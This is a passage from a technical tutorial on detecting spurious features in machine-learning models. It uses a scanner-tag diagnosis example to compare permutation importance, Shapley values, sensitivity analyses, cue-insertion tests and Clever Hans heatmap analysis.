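This model still follows the tag in every decision. But if a data scientist shuffles *t₁* alone, the new value matches *t₂* for half of the patients. The model's predictions for them don't change and are right 90% of the time. For the other half, the two copies cancel out, leaving only the clinical sign, which is right 80% of the time. Overall accuracy is the average, 85%, so shuffling lowers it by 5 points instead of 40.

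If the data scientist drops *t₁* and retrains, the new model gives *t₂* the full weight of 2.197 and is as accurate as before, so the drop-column score for *t₁* is zero. The score for *t₂* is also zero, for the same reason.

To recover the original score, the data scientist has to shuffle both copies with the same permutation, so that each patient gets both tags from one other patient. The copies still agree, but they match the diagnosis only half the time, so accuracy falls to 50%. With two separate permutations, the copies would disagree for half of the patients. The model would use the sign instead for those patients, and accuracy would fall only to 65%.

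| Test | Accuracy afterwards | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle one copy | 85% | 5 |
| Drop one copy and retrain | 90% | 0 |
| Shuffle both copies, each with its own permutation | 65% | 25 |
| Shuffle both copies with the same permutation | 50% | 40 |
| Drop both copies and retrain | 80% | 10 |

Other scores can even put the features in the wrong order, so that a reviewer sees the clinical sign first. Shuffling one copy raises log-loss by 0.124, while shuffling the sign raises it by 0.165. The average absolute Shapley value, computed with separate distributions, is 1.099 for each copy and 1.386 for the sign.

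More copies make the problem worse. With six copies, each has a weight of 0.366. Reversing one of them reduces the tags' combined weight from 2.197 to 1.465, which is still more than the sign's 1.386. Shuffling any single copy therefore changes no decisions, so its importance score, measured by the change in accuracy, is zero.

### Scoring features in groups

The remedy is to treat the copies as one feature and shuffle them together. Real columns are rarely exact copies, so the data scientist has to choose which ones to group, for example by computing the correlation between every pair and setting a threshold. Subasi, Cree and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Assessment of Interpretable and Explainable Machine Learning for Intrusion Detection*, counted a correlation of at least 0.95 as strong. By that standard, 15 of the 91 features in one of their datasets had a near-copy, as did 30 of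 the 77 in the other.

Pairwise correlations can miss a tag that is predictable only from several columns together. A more thorough check is to train a model to predict each column from all the others.

Groups can also be too large. In the scanner example, the correlation between the sign and the tag is 0.48. If a reviewer put them in one group, shuffling the group would lower performance by 40 points, which would show only that the model uses at least one of them. Grouping works best when all the members would be spurious for the same reason, like two exports of one tag.

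### A score for a feature the model ignores

Shapley values can show the opposite error, for example when a model with log-odds of 2.197*t*, which never uses the sign, is applied to a patient with *c* = *t* = +1.

Suppose the method uses conditional distributions, so that a revealed sign also counts as evidence about the hidden tag. Among patients with a positive sign, 80% are sick, so the share with a positive tag is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. The average tag among them is 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, and the expected log-odds are 2.197 × 0.48 = 1.055. Revealing the sign first therefore raises the prediction by 1.055, and revealing the tag afterwards adds the remaining 1.142. In the other order, the tag adds the full 2.197 and the sign adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are

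sign: (1.055 + 0) / 2 = 0.527

tag: (1.142 + 2.197) / 2 = 1.670

The sign gets 24% of the total, although changing it would never change the output. If the method instead draws each hidden feature from its own separate distribution, a hidden tag averages zero whatever the sign is, so the sign gets zero and the tag gets 2.197.

The same error could lead a hospital to reject a good model. For a model that uses only the sign, with log-odds of 1.386*c*, the conditional values for this patient are 1.054 for the sign and 0.333 for the tag. A reviewer would see the scanner tag credited for a diagnosis that doesn't depend on it.

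Conditional values have the advantage of using only combinations of features that actually occur. Kapar and colleagues point out that explanations that ignore correlations may be unrealistic given the data. Conditional values can also be useful when a model gets the tag's information from another column, such as the image resolution, because they still give the tag a share of the credit. But because they measure the information a feature carries rather than whether the model uses that feature, a search for spurious features still needs the separate distributions, even though some of the test inputs may be unrealistic.

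### Inputs that could never occur

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, argue that permuting correlated features makes importance scores unreliable because it creates unrealistic inputs. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column will mark some men as pregnant. The training data contain no such cases, so the model has to extrapolate, and its output depends on how that type of model behaves outside its training data.

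One simulation used ten features whose effects were known. Five of them had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five were strongly correlated. For random forests and neural networks, importance scores from shuffling one feature at a time ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. For linear models, the scores kept the correct order.

A smaller simulation showed where the extra importance came from. The outcome depended on *x₁* alone, but *x₂* was strongly correlated with *x₁*. Shuffling one feature created many cases with a high value of one and a low value of the other, a combination with hardly any training examples. For these cases, some trees predicted the average outcome of cases where both values were high, and others predicted the average where both were low. The forest's predictions changed with *x₂* as a result, and *x₂*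 received an importance score even though it had no effect on the outcome.

Correlation between features lowers a permutation score when the model splits its reliance between two correlated columns, and raises the score when shuffling produces erratic predictions.

Still, the forest does rely on *x₂*, since changing *x₂* changes its output. This matters little as long as *x₂* keeps following *x₁*, but people searching for spurious features usually worry that such a correlation will break. The sign and the tag disagree for 26% of patients at the training hospital and for 50% at the second. Shuffling the tag predicted the model's failure at the second hospital because it broke the correlation in the same way as the change of hospital. The objection is strongest for combinations that are impossible everywhere, such as pregnant men, which no change of hospital will make common.

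Impossible combinations can also produce very large scores. In the duplicated example, weights of 12.197 for *t₁* and −10 for *t₂* sum to 2.197, so the predictions for real patients are the same as with the equal split. But shuffling *t₁* raises the log-loss by about 9.5, compared with 0.124 for the equal split. Without a penalty on large weights, nothing in the training data rules this model out.

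Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, found scores of this kind on the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. They trained a linear regression with a term for each pair of features. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots gave a score of about 220 in squared error, although the variance of the house values was only 84. The score for the crime rate was about 95. When they shuffled in a way that took the correlations into account, the two scores fell to about 0.72 and 0.65, and property tax and access to highways had the highest scores instead.

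Extrapolation also distorted this model's SHAP values. The model predicted a value of 6.0 for a house whose actual value was 8.8, on a scale where the average was 22.5. The house's SHAP value for property tax was 448, and the calculation had used predictions as low as −1,000. Extrapolation had little effect on a random forest trained on the same data, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the type of model.

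When importance scores are computed from unrealistic inputs, people can also hide which features a model relies on. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that LIME and SHAP can be manipulated.

### Shuffling among similar cases

One reply to the extrapolation objection is conditional permutation, which Strobl and colleagues proposed for random forests in 2008. The data scientist shuffles a feature only among cases with similar values of the other features, so pregnancy, for example, would move only between women.

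In the original scanner example, this means shuffling the tag separately among patients with a positive sign and patients with a negative one. Among those with a positive sign, 80% are sick and 74% have a positive tag. After the shuffle, the tag matches the diagnosis for 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 = 64.4% of them, and the figure is the same for patients with a negative sign. The score is therefore 25.6 points instead of 40, because it leaves out the information that the tag shares with the sign.

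Conditional permutation does worse on the duplicated tag. Patients with the same value of *t₂* all have the same value of *t₁*, so shuffling *t₁* among them changes nothing, and each copy gets a score of zero. The method removes the impossible inputs, but it hides the spurious feature completely unless the data scientist also groups the copies. Shuffling both copies together among patients with the same sign gives 25.6 points again, without creating any impossible pair.

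Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct conditional scores for Hooker and Mentch's ten-feature simulation. As the correlation between the first two features rises from 0 to 0.9, the score for each falls from 0.167 to 0.033. Both features keep a coefficient of 1, so the way the formula uses them doesn't change.

The method also needs an estimate of how each feature depends on the others. Fisher and colleagues explain that matching cases exactly works only if there are few columns with few values each, because otherwise matches are too rare. As an alternative, they train a second model to predict the feature from the other columns, then shuffle only the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. This assumes that the residuals vary the same way for every kind of case.

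Shuffling residuals can still create values outside the feature's real range. Borgonovo and colleagues therefore convert each column to a normal distribution by rank, shuffle the residuals of the converted data, and convert back. They prove that the new cases follow the original distribution if the data have a Gaussian copula, meaning that the converted columns follow a multivariate normal distribution. A second method in the paper made a weaker correction, reducing the zoning score in the housing data only from 220 to 54.

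Retraining avoids unrealistic inputs too, because the developer tests every model on real cases. In Hooker and Mentch's simulation, retraining and conditional methods agreed on the order of the features and gave the correlated pair lower scores. In a random forest trained on hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they only shuffled its column and low when they then retrained the model. As with drop-column importance, the low rank doesn't show that the original model ignored the column. The most reliable diagnostic Hooker and Mentch know of for correlated features is to remove or permute pairs jointly and then retrain.

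### Equally accurate models that rely on different features

When two columns contain the same information, the training data can't determine which one a model should use. A model that puts the whole weight of 2.197 on *t₁* makes the same predictions at the training hospital as one that puts it all on *t₂*. Shuffling *t₁* lowers the first model's performance by 40 points and doesn't change the second's, and both importance scores are correct.

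Fisher and colleagues call the set of models that predict nearly as well as a reference model a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. They call the range of reliance ratios across this set model class reliance.

With a single tag column, every model in the scanner example that reaches 90% accuracy must follow the tag, so its reliance on the tag is exactly 5. With two copies, reliance on *t₁* ranges from 1 to 5, even if the developers accept no loss of accuracy. Models with a reliance of 1 on *t₁* use *t₂* instead, so the low score doesn't show that developers can avoid the tag without losing accuracy. If the data scientist scores the two copies as one feature, reliance is again exactly 5.

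Fisher and colleagues used the range to study COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. They couldn't examine the model itself, so they looked at models that predicted its scores relatively well. They concluded that race, sex and potential proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion depends on the assumption that at least one well-performing model in their chosen class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. They noted that computing the range for neural networks was an unsolved problem.

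A hospital reviewer therefore has to score the exact model that staff will use. Good scores for last year's version, or for another team's equally accurate model, are not evidence that this model ignores the tag. Retraining on the same data can change which features a model relies on, and held-out accuracy may not show the change.

### Disagreement between methods

Explanation methods can also disagree about a single trained model. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. The data scientists counted it as a disagreement if the methods had different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs, but they did not expect the raw numbers to match. One participant had seen bankruptcy contribute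 positively to a loan denial in one explanation and negatively in another.

Two methods can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct. For a patient with a tag of −1, the gradient of the scanner model's log-odds with respect to the tag is +2.197, because raising the tag would raise the predicted risk. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives −2.197, because a tag of −1 lowers the predicted risk compared with a tag of zero.

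Krishna and colleagues compared six methods of scoring feature importance on tables, text and images. For a neural network trained on seven features from the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, but both disagreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. For a news classifier, most pairs of methods agreed on the positions of fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. On images, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and a version of SHAP, which scored whole regions, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels.

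These figures show how often a reviewer's conclusion could depend on the choice of method, but not which method is right, because nobody knew what the models relied on. When practitioners saw conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses indicated that they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. It is better to decide first what the review has to establish, such as whether the output changes when the tag changes, and then choose a method that measures it.

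Importance methods can also agree with each other and still mislead. In the example with the duplicated tag, permutation importance in log-loss and average Shapley values both rank the sign above either copy of the tag, and both rankings are misleading. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control the amount of disagreement when they train a model. This could make explanations less confusing, but a model whose explanations agree may still rely on a spurious feature.

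### Stable and unstable rankings in intrusion detection

Subasi and colleagues compared importance scores for decision trees, linear classifiers and small neural networks trained to separate attacks from normal activity in two datasets of network traffic. On the first dataset, from a 5G network, the rankings were fairly stable. The decision trees had the same two top features under permutation importance, SHAP and the trees' built-in scores, and these two did not seem to change with the random seed. One of them was also the top feature for the neural networks.

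On the second dataset, UDBLag, the top features changed with the method, the type of model and the seed. In this dataset, 30 of 77 features had a near-copy, so correlation may be part of the reason. But the datasets also differ in other ways, such as the share of normal traffic, which is about 0.6% in UDBLag and 39% in the 5G data. Removing the strongly correlated features changed the lists of top features, and the researchers concluded that correlation was another source of inconsistency.

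Subasi and colleagues also changed settings for training the neural network on UDBLag, such as how many examples it processed at a time. The SHAP rankings changed, even though accuracy and other standard measures moved by no more than 0.1%. They concluded that importance scores have no practical value for cybersecurity experts.

Their experiments don't fully support such a broad conclusion. The researchers trained a new model for each seed or setting, and equally accurate models can rely on different features, so some of the changes in ranking may have correctly reflected differences between the models. To find out how much of the instability came from the scores, they would have had to recompute the scores for a single trained model with different random shuffles and samples.

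## Sensitivity tests: changing an input and measuring the output

A sensitivity test measures a model's reliance on an input directly, by changing the input and recording how much the output changes. Engineers tested simulations of rivers and nuclear plants this way long before machine learning became popular. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues argue in *Position Paper* (2023) that most methods for interpreting models, including permutation importance and Shapley values, are forms of sensitivity analysis. They also argue that machine-learning researchers reinvented some of these methods without knowing the older work.

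Local tests examine the model around a single case. Global tests vary the inputs over their whole range, usually all of them at once.

### Changing one input for one patient

The LIME example already included the simplest sensitivity test, which is to switch one input and rerun the model. For a patient with *c* = *t* = +1, switching the tag lowers the predicted probability of disease from 0.973 to 0.308 and reverses the diagnosis, while switching the clinical sign lowers it only to 0.692. Three runs of the model are enough to show that this patient's diagnosis depends on the tag.

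*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang et al., 2020) reports that financial institutions want to test small changes to inputs, since an unexpectedly large response can reveal an unstable model. But small changes can greatly understate a model's reliance on a tag. For this patient, the gradient with respect to the tag is 0.058, which suggests a fall of about 12 percentage points for the two-unit change from +1 to −1. The actual fall is 67 points. The test should use the full change because a real scanner prints one tag or the other.

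### Sweeping a feature over its range

For a feature with many values, such as age, a data scientist can take one patient, try each age in turn and plot the predictions. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, call the result an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The average of the ICE curves for all cases is the older partial dependence curve. Its height at a value *v* is

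PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, other features of case i)

The scanner tag has only two values, so each ICE curve is a line between two points. It rises from 0.308 to 0.973 for patients with a positive sign and from 0.027 to 0.692 for the others. The partial dependence curve rises from 0.167 to 0.833.

Averaging can hide a strong effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which an outcome rose steeply with one feature for half the cases and fell just as steeply for the rest, depending on another feature. They trained a model made of many decision trees. Its partial dependence curve for the first feature was nearly flat, but the ICE curves formed two clear groups, one rising and one falling. The same would happen with the scanner tag if two clinics used opposite tags for their sick patients and the clinic was also an input to the model. The average curve could then be flat even if the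 model used the tag in every decision.

The same thing happened with real house prices. A random forest's average curve for the age of a district's houses was mostly flat. The individual curves tended to rise in districts with more rooms per house than the median and fall in districts with fewer.

When many cases are plotted, ICE curves overlap and become hard to read, as *VINE* (2019) points out. Goldstein and colleagues suggest starting all the curves from the same height, or plotting their slopes, so that differences in shape stand out.

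Both kinds of curve also use unrealistic inputs when features are correlated, just as shuffling does. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to reduce this problem. The data scientist divides the feature's range into narrow intervals. For each case, the feature moves only from the lower to the upper end of the interval that the case is already in. The average changes, added up from the lowest interval to the value of interest, form the curve:

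ALE(v) = Σₖ average over cases in interval k of [ f(upper end, other features) − f(lower end, other features) ] − constant

Apley tested this on 200 cases with two nearly equal features, *x₁* and *x₂*, and an outcome of *x₁* + *x₂*². The data contained no cases with a low *x₁* and a high *x₂*, so a decision tree had to extrapolate to them. The extrapolated predictions made the partial dependence curve for *x₁* much too high at low values, while the ALE curve was close to the true effect. In 50 repetitions with noisy outcomes and neural networks, ALE was close every time and partial dependence was often badly wrong. ALE also needs only two model runs per case for each feature, compared with 50 for a partial dependence curve drawn at 50 points.

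ALE offers no such protection for the scanner tag, because a feature with two values has only one interval and the tag still has to jump from −1 to +1.

Comparing the average predictions for patients who really have each value, without editing any inputs, can overstate an input's effect because other inputs may vary with it. In the scanner example, the average prediction is 20% for patients with a negative sign and 80% for those with a positive one, a difference of 60 points. But changing the sign moves the prediction by only 28 points. The rest of the difference comes from the tag, which usually agrees with the sign.

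### Checking the direction of an effect

A reviewer can also check whether a feature moves the output in the expected direction. In the pneumonia model, switching the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" lowers the predicted risk, which would expose the problem. For a numerical feature, the reviewer can run a monotonicity check, raising the value step by step for many patients and counting how often the risk moves the wrong way.

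The scanner tag passes this check. Changing it from −1 to +1 raises the predicted risk for every patient, just as a good blood test would. Checking direction can therefore expose a feature that a model uses backwards, but not one that predicts the label in a plausible direction for a bad reason.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a case that would produce a chosen prediction, such as the opposite diagnosis. In the scanner example, the smallest such change for every patient is to alter only the scanner tag. A reviewer who learns that the model would have declared a patient healthy with a different tag can see the problem without further statistics.

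Duplicated features can hide the problem here too. In the earlier model with six copies of the tag, if a patient's sign and tags are all +1, reversing the diagnosis takes five changes when only tags change, but three when the sign changes along with two tags. The smallest counterfactual therefore includes the clinical sign, which makes the model look more sensible than it is.

With numerical features, the "smallest" change also depends on how the data scientist compares, for example, ten years of age with one degree of temperature. Bhatt and colleagues report that plausible counterfactuals are hard to find, and that many tools use crude approximations or return the closest training case from the other class.

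### Sobol indices

Sobol indices measure how much of the variation in a model's output comes from each input. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, define the first-order index of feature *i* as

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

where Y is the output. The numerator is the variance of the average output as Xᵢ changes. The total index adds the variation from every interaction that involves the feature. If the inputs are independent, it equals the share of variance that remains when all the other features are known.

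An input's first-order and total indices can be very different. In the earlier example, where the model predicts whether two coin flips differ, each flip has a first-order index of 0 and a total index of 1, because all of the variation comes from the interaction between the flips.

In the scanner example, the log-odds are a sum. If the sign and tag are independent, the sign contributes 1.386² = 1.92 to the variance (a share of 0.28) and the tag contributes 2.197² = 4.83 (a share of 0.72). These shares change if the reviewer chooses another output or if the calculation includes the real correlation of 0.48 between the sign and tag.

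| Output and inputs | First-order, sign | First-order, tag | Total, sign | Total, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds, independent | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Probability, independent | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Decision, independent | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Log-odds, correlation 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.38 |

In the last row, the first-order indices add up to 1.47 because each includes the variation that the sign and tag share. The total indices are smaller than the first-order ones, which can't happen with independent inputs. The indices no longer divide the variance into separate parts. Iooss and Lemaître assume independent inputs in their review, and *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) lists independence as a condition for using the indices.

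The independent version is better for finding spurious features, as it was for Shapley values. At the second hospital, the tag is unrelated to the sign, so 0.28 and 0.72 are the true shares there. With the correlation included, the sign would have a first-order index of 0.23 even in a model that used only the tag, although the sign's total index would be zero.

### Morris screening as a cheaper alternative

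Sobol indices can require many runs of the model. Iooss and Lemaître put the usual cost at about 10,000 runs to estimate one input's index to within 10%. Morris screening is a cheaper way to find the inputs that matter. It starts from a random case, changes one input at a time by a fixed step Δ, and calculates the elementary effect of each change:

Eⱼ = [ f(x with feature j moved by Δ) − f(x) ] / Δ

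After several random starts, the analyst averages the absolute effects of each input. A large average means the input has a strong influence. A large standard deviation means its effect varies with the input values, because its relationship to the output is nonlinear or it interacts with other inputs.

The method takes *r*(*p* + 1) runs for *r* starts and *p* inputs. With ten starts, a table with 30 features would need 310 runs, compared with about 300,000 for Sobol indices at 10,000 runs per feature. Iooss and Lemaître needed 45 runs to screen the eight inputs of a flood model, and found that three had no influence on either output. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (2018) cites earlier work in which screening agreed well with total Sobol indices.

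When each feature is changed across its full range in one step, the average effect on the scanner model's probability is 0.28 for the sign and 0.67 for the tag. Both standard deviations are zero because changing one feature has the same effect whatever the value of the other.

### Inserting a suspected cue

When a reviewer already suspects a particular cue, the simplest test is to add it to inputs that lack it and count how many predictions change. Adebayo and colleagues measure this with a "spurious score". They take inputs that lack the cue and that the model doesn't assign to the class associated with it, then add the cue. The score is the share of these inputs that the model now assigns to that class. For example, if a hospital tag appears on X-rays of young children in the training data, they paste the tag onto X-rays that the model has assigned to older patients.

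They called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for any tested cue, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. They used these labels to choose models for experiments on explanation methods. A score between the two thresholds means that the cue changes some predictions, too many for "normal" but too few for "spurious".

The scanner model has a score of 1 because every patient it classifies as healthy has a tag of −1, and changing the tag to +1 makes it classify all of them as sick. A model that uses only the sign has a score of 0.

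The score counts only changes of decision, so, like accuracy, it can miss a weaker cue. If *t* is the blood test and *c* the scanner tag, changing *c* from −1 to +1 raises the predicted risk of a patient with a negative blood test from 2.7% to 30.8%. That is still below 50%, so the score for *c* is 0 and the model counts as normal, even though the tag multiplied the predicted risk by more than ten. A reviewer should also record the change in probability.

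### Removing the legitimate signal

A reviewer who doesn't know which cue to look for can remove the information the model is supposed to use. If accuracy stays high, something else in the data must predict the label. In the scanner example, replacing the clinical sign with a random value leaves accuracy at 90%.

Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, applied this idea to five collections of clinical speech. Software identified the speech in each recording, and the researchers cut it out and joined the near-silent parts that were left. They trained a classifier on this near-silence and compared it with one trained on the full recordings. About 80% of the speakers were in the training data and the rest in the test data, so no speaker was in both.

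TORGO contains recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. DAIC-WOZ contains interviews for detecting depression, and Neurovoz and MDVR-KCL are for detecting Parkinson's disease. UCLASS contains recordings only of people who stutter, so the researchers predicted where each recording was made. The table gives the weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives larger classes more weight, for three ways of turning sound into features: 88 standard acoustic measures, a set of 6,373 measures, and the internal values of a neural network called wav2vec 2.0.

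| Collection | 88 measures: full / silence | 6,373 measures: full / silence | wav2vec 2.0: full / silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.72 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.90 |
| UCLASS (recording site) | 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.85 / 0.89 |
| DAIC-WOZ | 0.75 / 0.66 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.74 |
| Neurovoz | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.75 / 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.74 / 0.46 |

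For TORGO and UCLASS, silence gave better results than the full recordings with all three sets of features. For MDVR-KCL, it gave much worse results. Jouaiti and Ma conclude that properties of the recordings, such as background noise or the microphone, may be inflating the results reported for these collections.

Some of the scores are weaker evidence than they look. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the test group contained about three people, and one unusual recording could have changed the score a lot. In DAIC-WOZ, 209 of the 275 participants are not depressed. If the test group had the same proportion, a classifier that labeled everyone as not depressed would have a weighted F1 of 0.66, about the same as two of the three silence scores. The silence may also contain legitimate information. Dysarthria can affect breathing, for example, and breathing between words would still count as silence.

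Jouaiti and Ma also trained new models on silence. The results show that silence contains information about the label, but not whether a model trained on full recordings uses it. To find out, a reviewer would have to test the original model on the silent version. In another experiment, which was closer to this, Jouaiti and Ma trained models on only the first second of each recording and tested them on full recordings. For DAIC-WOZ, the score was 0.75, the same as after training on full recordings, although 84% of the first seconds contained no speech.

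They also computed Shapley values for TORGO and found that the most important features measured loudness, which can depend on the distance to the microphone. After they adjusted all the recordings to the same average volume, other features became the most important for full recordings, but the score for silence rose slightly, to 0.92. The Shapley values had identified a plausible cue, but the removal test showed that correcting it had not solved the problem.

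Jouaiti and Ma cite a study of chest X-rays in which covering the lungs did not reduce the performance of some models for detecting COVID-19. They also cite a study in which Alzheimer's classifiers were nearly 100% accurate on the silent parts of recordings from the Pitt corpus.

### Why a direct test can settle what an attribution cannot

An attribution combines many outputs of a model into one number per feature, and models that behave very differently can produce the same number. Suppose a tag's brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1, and the tag in a patient's image has a brightness of 0.8. One model predicts a risk of 0.5 whatever the brightness. In a second model, the risk falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.2 as brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then rises by 0.1 for each further 0.1 of brightness. Both models predict 0.5 for this patient and for a black tag, so Integrated Gradients with a black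 baseline gives brightness an attribution of zero in both. But if a reviewer changes the brightness to 0.7 and then 0.9, the second model predicts 0.4 and 0.6, which shows that it relies on brightness.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general for a large class of methods, those that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average baseline output. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions.

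The theorem concerns how a model responds when one feature changes within a chosen range around a case. It makes two further assumptions:

1. The feature can vary continuously around the case, and the baseline includes at least some values outside the chosen range. The researchers say that the proof extends to features with separate values, as long as there are more than a few.

2. The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size usually are.

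Under these assumptions, for any response inside the range and any attribution, some model has both. Now consider any rule that uses the attribution to decide whether the model responds to the feature. Let *p* be the lowest probability, over all models that do respond, that the rule detects the response. Let *q* be the lowest probability, over all models that don't, that the rule correctly clears them. The theorem states that

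p + q ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives *p* = *q* = 0.5, which reaches this limit, so no rule based on the attribution alone can guarantee a better result.

This result is about the worst case. It doesn't show that attributions are useless for the models people actually train, and it doesn't apply to the scanner example, where the log-odds are linear and each feature has only two values. Shapley values gave the right answer there. The assumptions also exclude the case where the chosen range contains the whole baseline. In the brightness example, Integrated Gradients gives exactly the effect of turning the tag black, even though it misses the effect of smaller changes.

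Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could identify the features with the largest effects on the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. Each image feature was a single pixel, so the results are weaker evidence about methods that score a whole tag.

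*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents another impossibility result, for much simpler functions with just one group of correlated features. It also proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together.

Running the model directly avoids the problem because the reviewer observes the response in question. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the output can't change faster than a known rate *L*. To detect a response of at least ε within a range δ, a reviewer tries *n* random values of the feature. The test never raises a false alarm, and the probability of detecting a real response is at least

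1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

With *L* = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92% for one feature. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that change together. For a ten-pixel watermark, the researchers estimate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of such responses. A reviewer who knows what the watermark looks like can avoid this search by adding or removing the whole mark.

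### Limits of sensitivity tests

A direct test shows only how the model responds to the reviewer's particular edit. A tag pasted onto an X-ray may have sharper edges than a real one, and a black rectangle over the lungs is unlike anything in the training data. The model may be responding to these artifacts rather than to the tag or the missing lungs. One control is to paste a meaningless patch of the same size in the same place. If the predictions change just as often, the test hasn't shown that the tag matters.

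Many edits also change several things at once. Jouaiti and Ma repeated their experiments after using software to reduce the background noise. With the 88 measures, the silence score for TORGO fell from 0.90 to 0.74, as expected if noise were the cue. But with the 6,373 measures, the silence score for MDVR-KCL rose from 0.52 to 0.87. We can't tell from the scores alone whether the software left traces of its own that differed between the recordings or the rise was due to chance, which is possible because the test group had only about seven speakers.

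Editing too little can instead hide a model's reliance on the scanner. If the reviewer changes the tag but not the image resolution, a model that can identify the scanner from the resolution may give the same output. With two equally weighted copies of the tag, inserting only one changes the diagnosis for 26% of the patients the model had classified as healthy, so the spurious score falls from 1 to 0.26. Testing every pair of features would reveal this interaction, but a table with 30 features has 435 pairs, and pairwise tests could still miss a tag with six copies.

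Finally, a sensitivity test covers only the changes that someone thinks to make. A reviewer who tests the tag, the border and the brightness learns nothing about a blur that nobody has noticed. Removing the legitimate signal can show that something else predicts the label, but not what that is. Similarly, Pfungst's blinders showed that Hans needed to see the questioner, but not what the horse was looking for. Jouaiti and Ma have not yet identified which properties of the silence predict the diagnosis.

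## Searching a whole dataset for cues nobody had named

A reviewer can test whether a model relies on a tag by pasting the tag onto other pictures, but only after noticing it. An image's features are thousands of pixels, with no single feature for the tag. The same pixel may show part of a tag in one picture and grass in the next, so its importance score reveals little.

A heatmap can show that a model uses the tag in one picture, but someone has to look at the heatmap. PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs for testing image classifiers, has 9,963 images. Reading one heatmap per image, at ten seconds each, would take about 28 hours, and the reader would have to notice when a pattern resembled one seen hundreds of pictures earlier.

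Averaging the heatmaps is faster but can hide a cue. Suppose a tag appears in a fifth of the pictures and gets half the relevance in each. In the average heatmap, it gets a tenth of the relevance. If the tag is equally likely to be in any of the four corners, each corner gets only 2.5%.

### The copyright tag on horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two classifiers on the PASCAL VOC image dataset. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that computes statistics of small image patches and combines them with fixed weights. The other was a neural network first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. They scored almost the same at recognising horses, with an average precision of 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the network. Average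 precision is high when a classifier ranks pictures of horses above the others.

Heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation showed that the network relied on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on a copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures in both the training and the test data had such a tag, because they came from the same online collection of horse photographs. Researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing the tags.

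Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited some pictures and confirmed that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag the heatmap had highlighted. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier's prediction changed from "car" to "horse".

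They first found the tag by reading heatmaps one at a time. The tag also shows up in the average heatmap for horses, because it is nearly always in the same part of the picture. Averaging is therefore still worth trying first, although it would work less well for a cue that is rarer or appears in different places.

### Spectral relevance analysis

Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort the heatmaps automatically, so that a person has to inspect only a few groups. It works in five steps:

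1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of a class.

2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size. For PASCAL VOC, the researchers used a 20 × 20 grid and added up the relevance in each cell.

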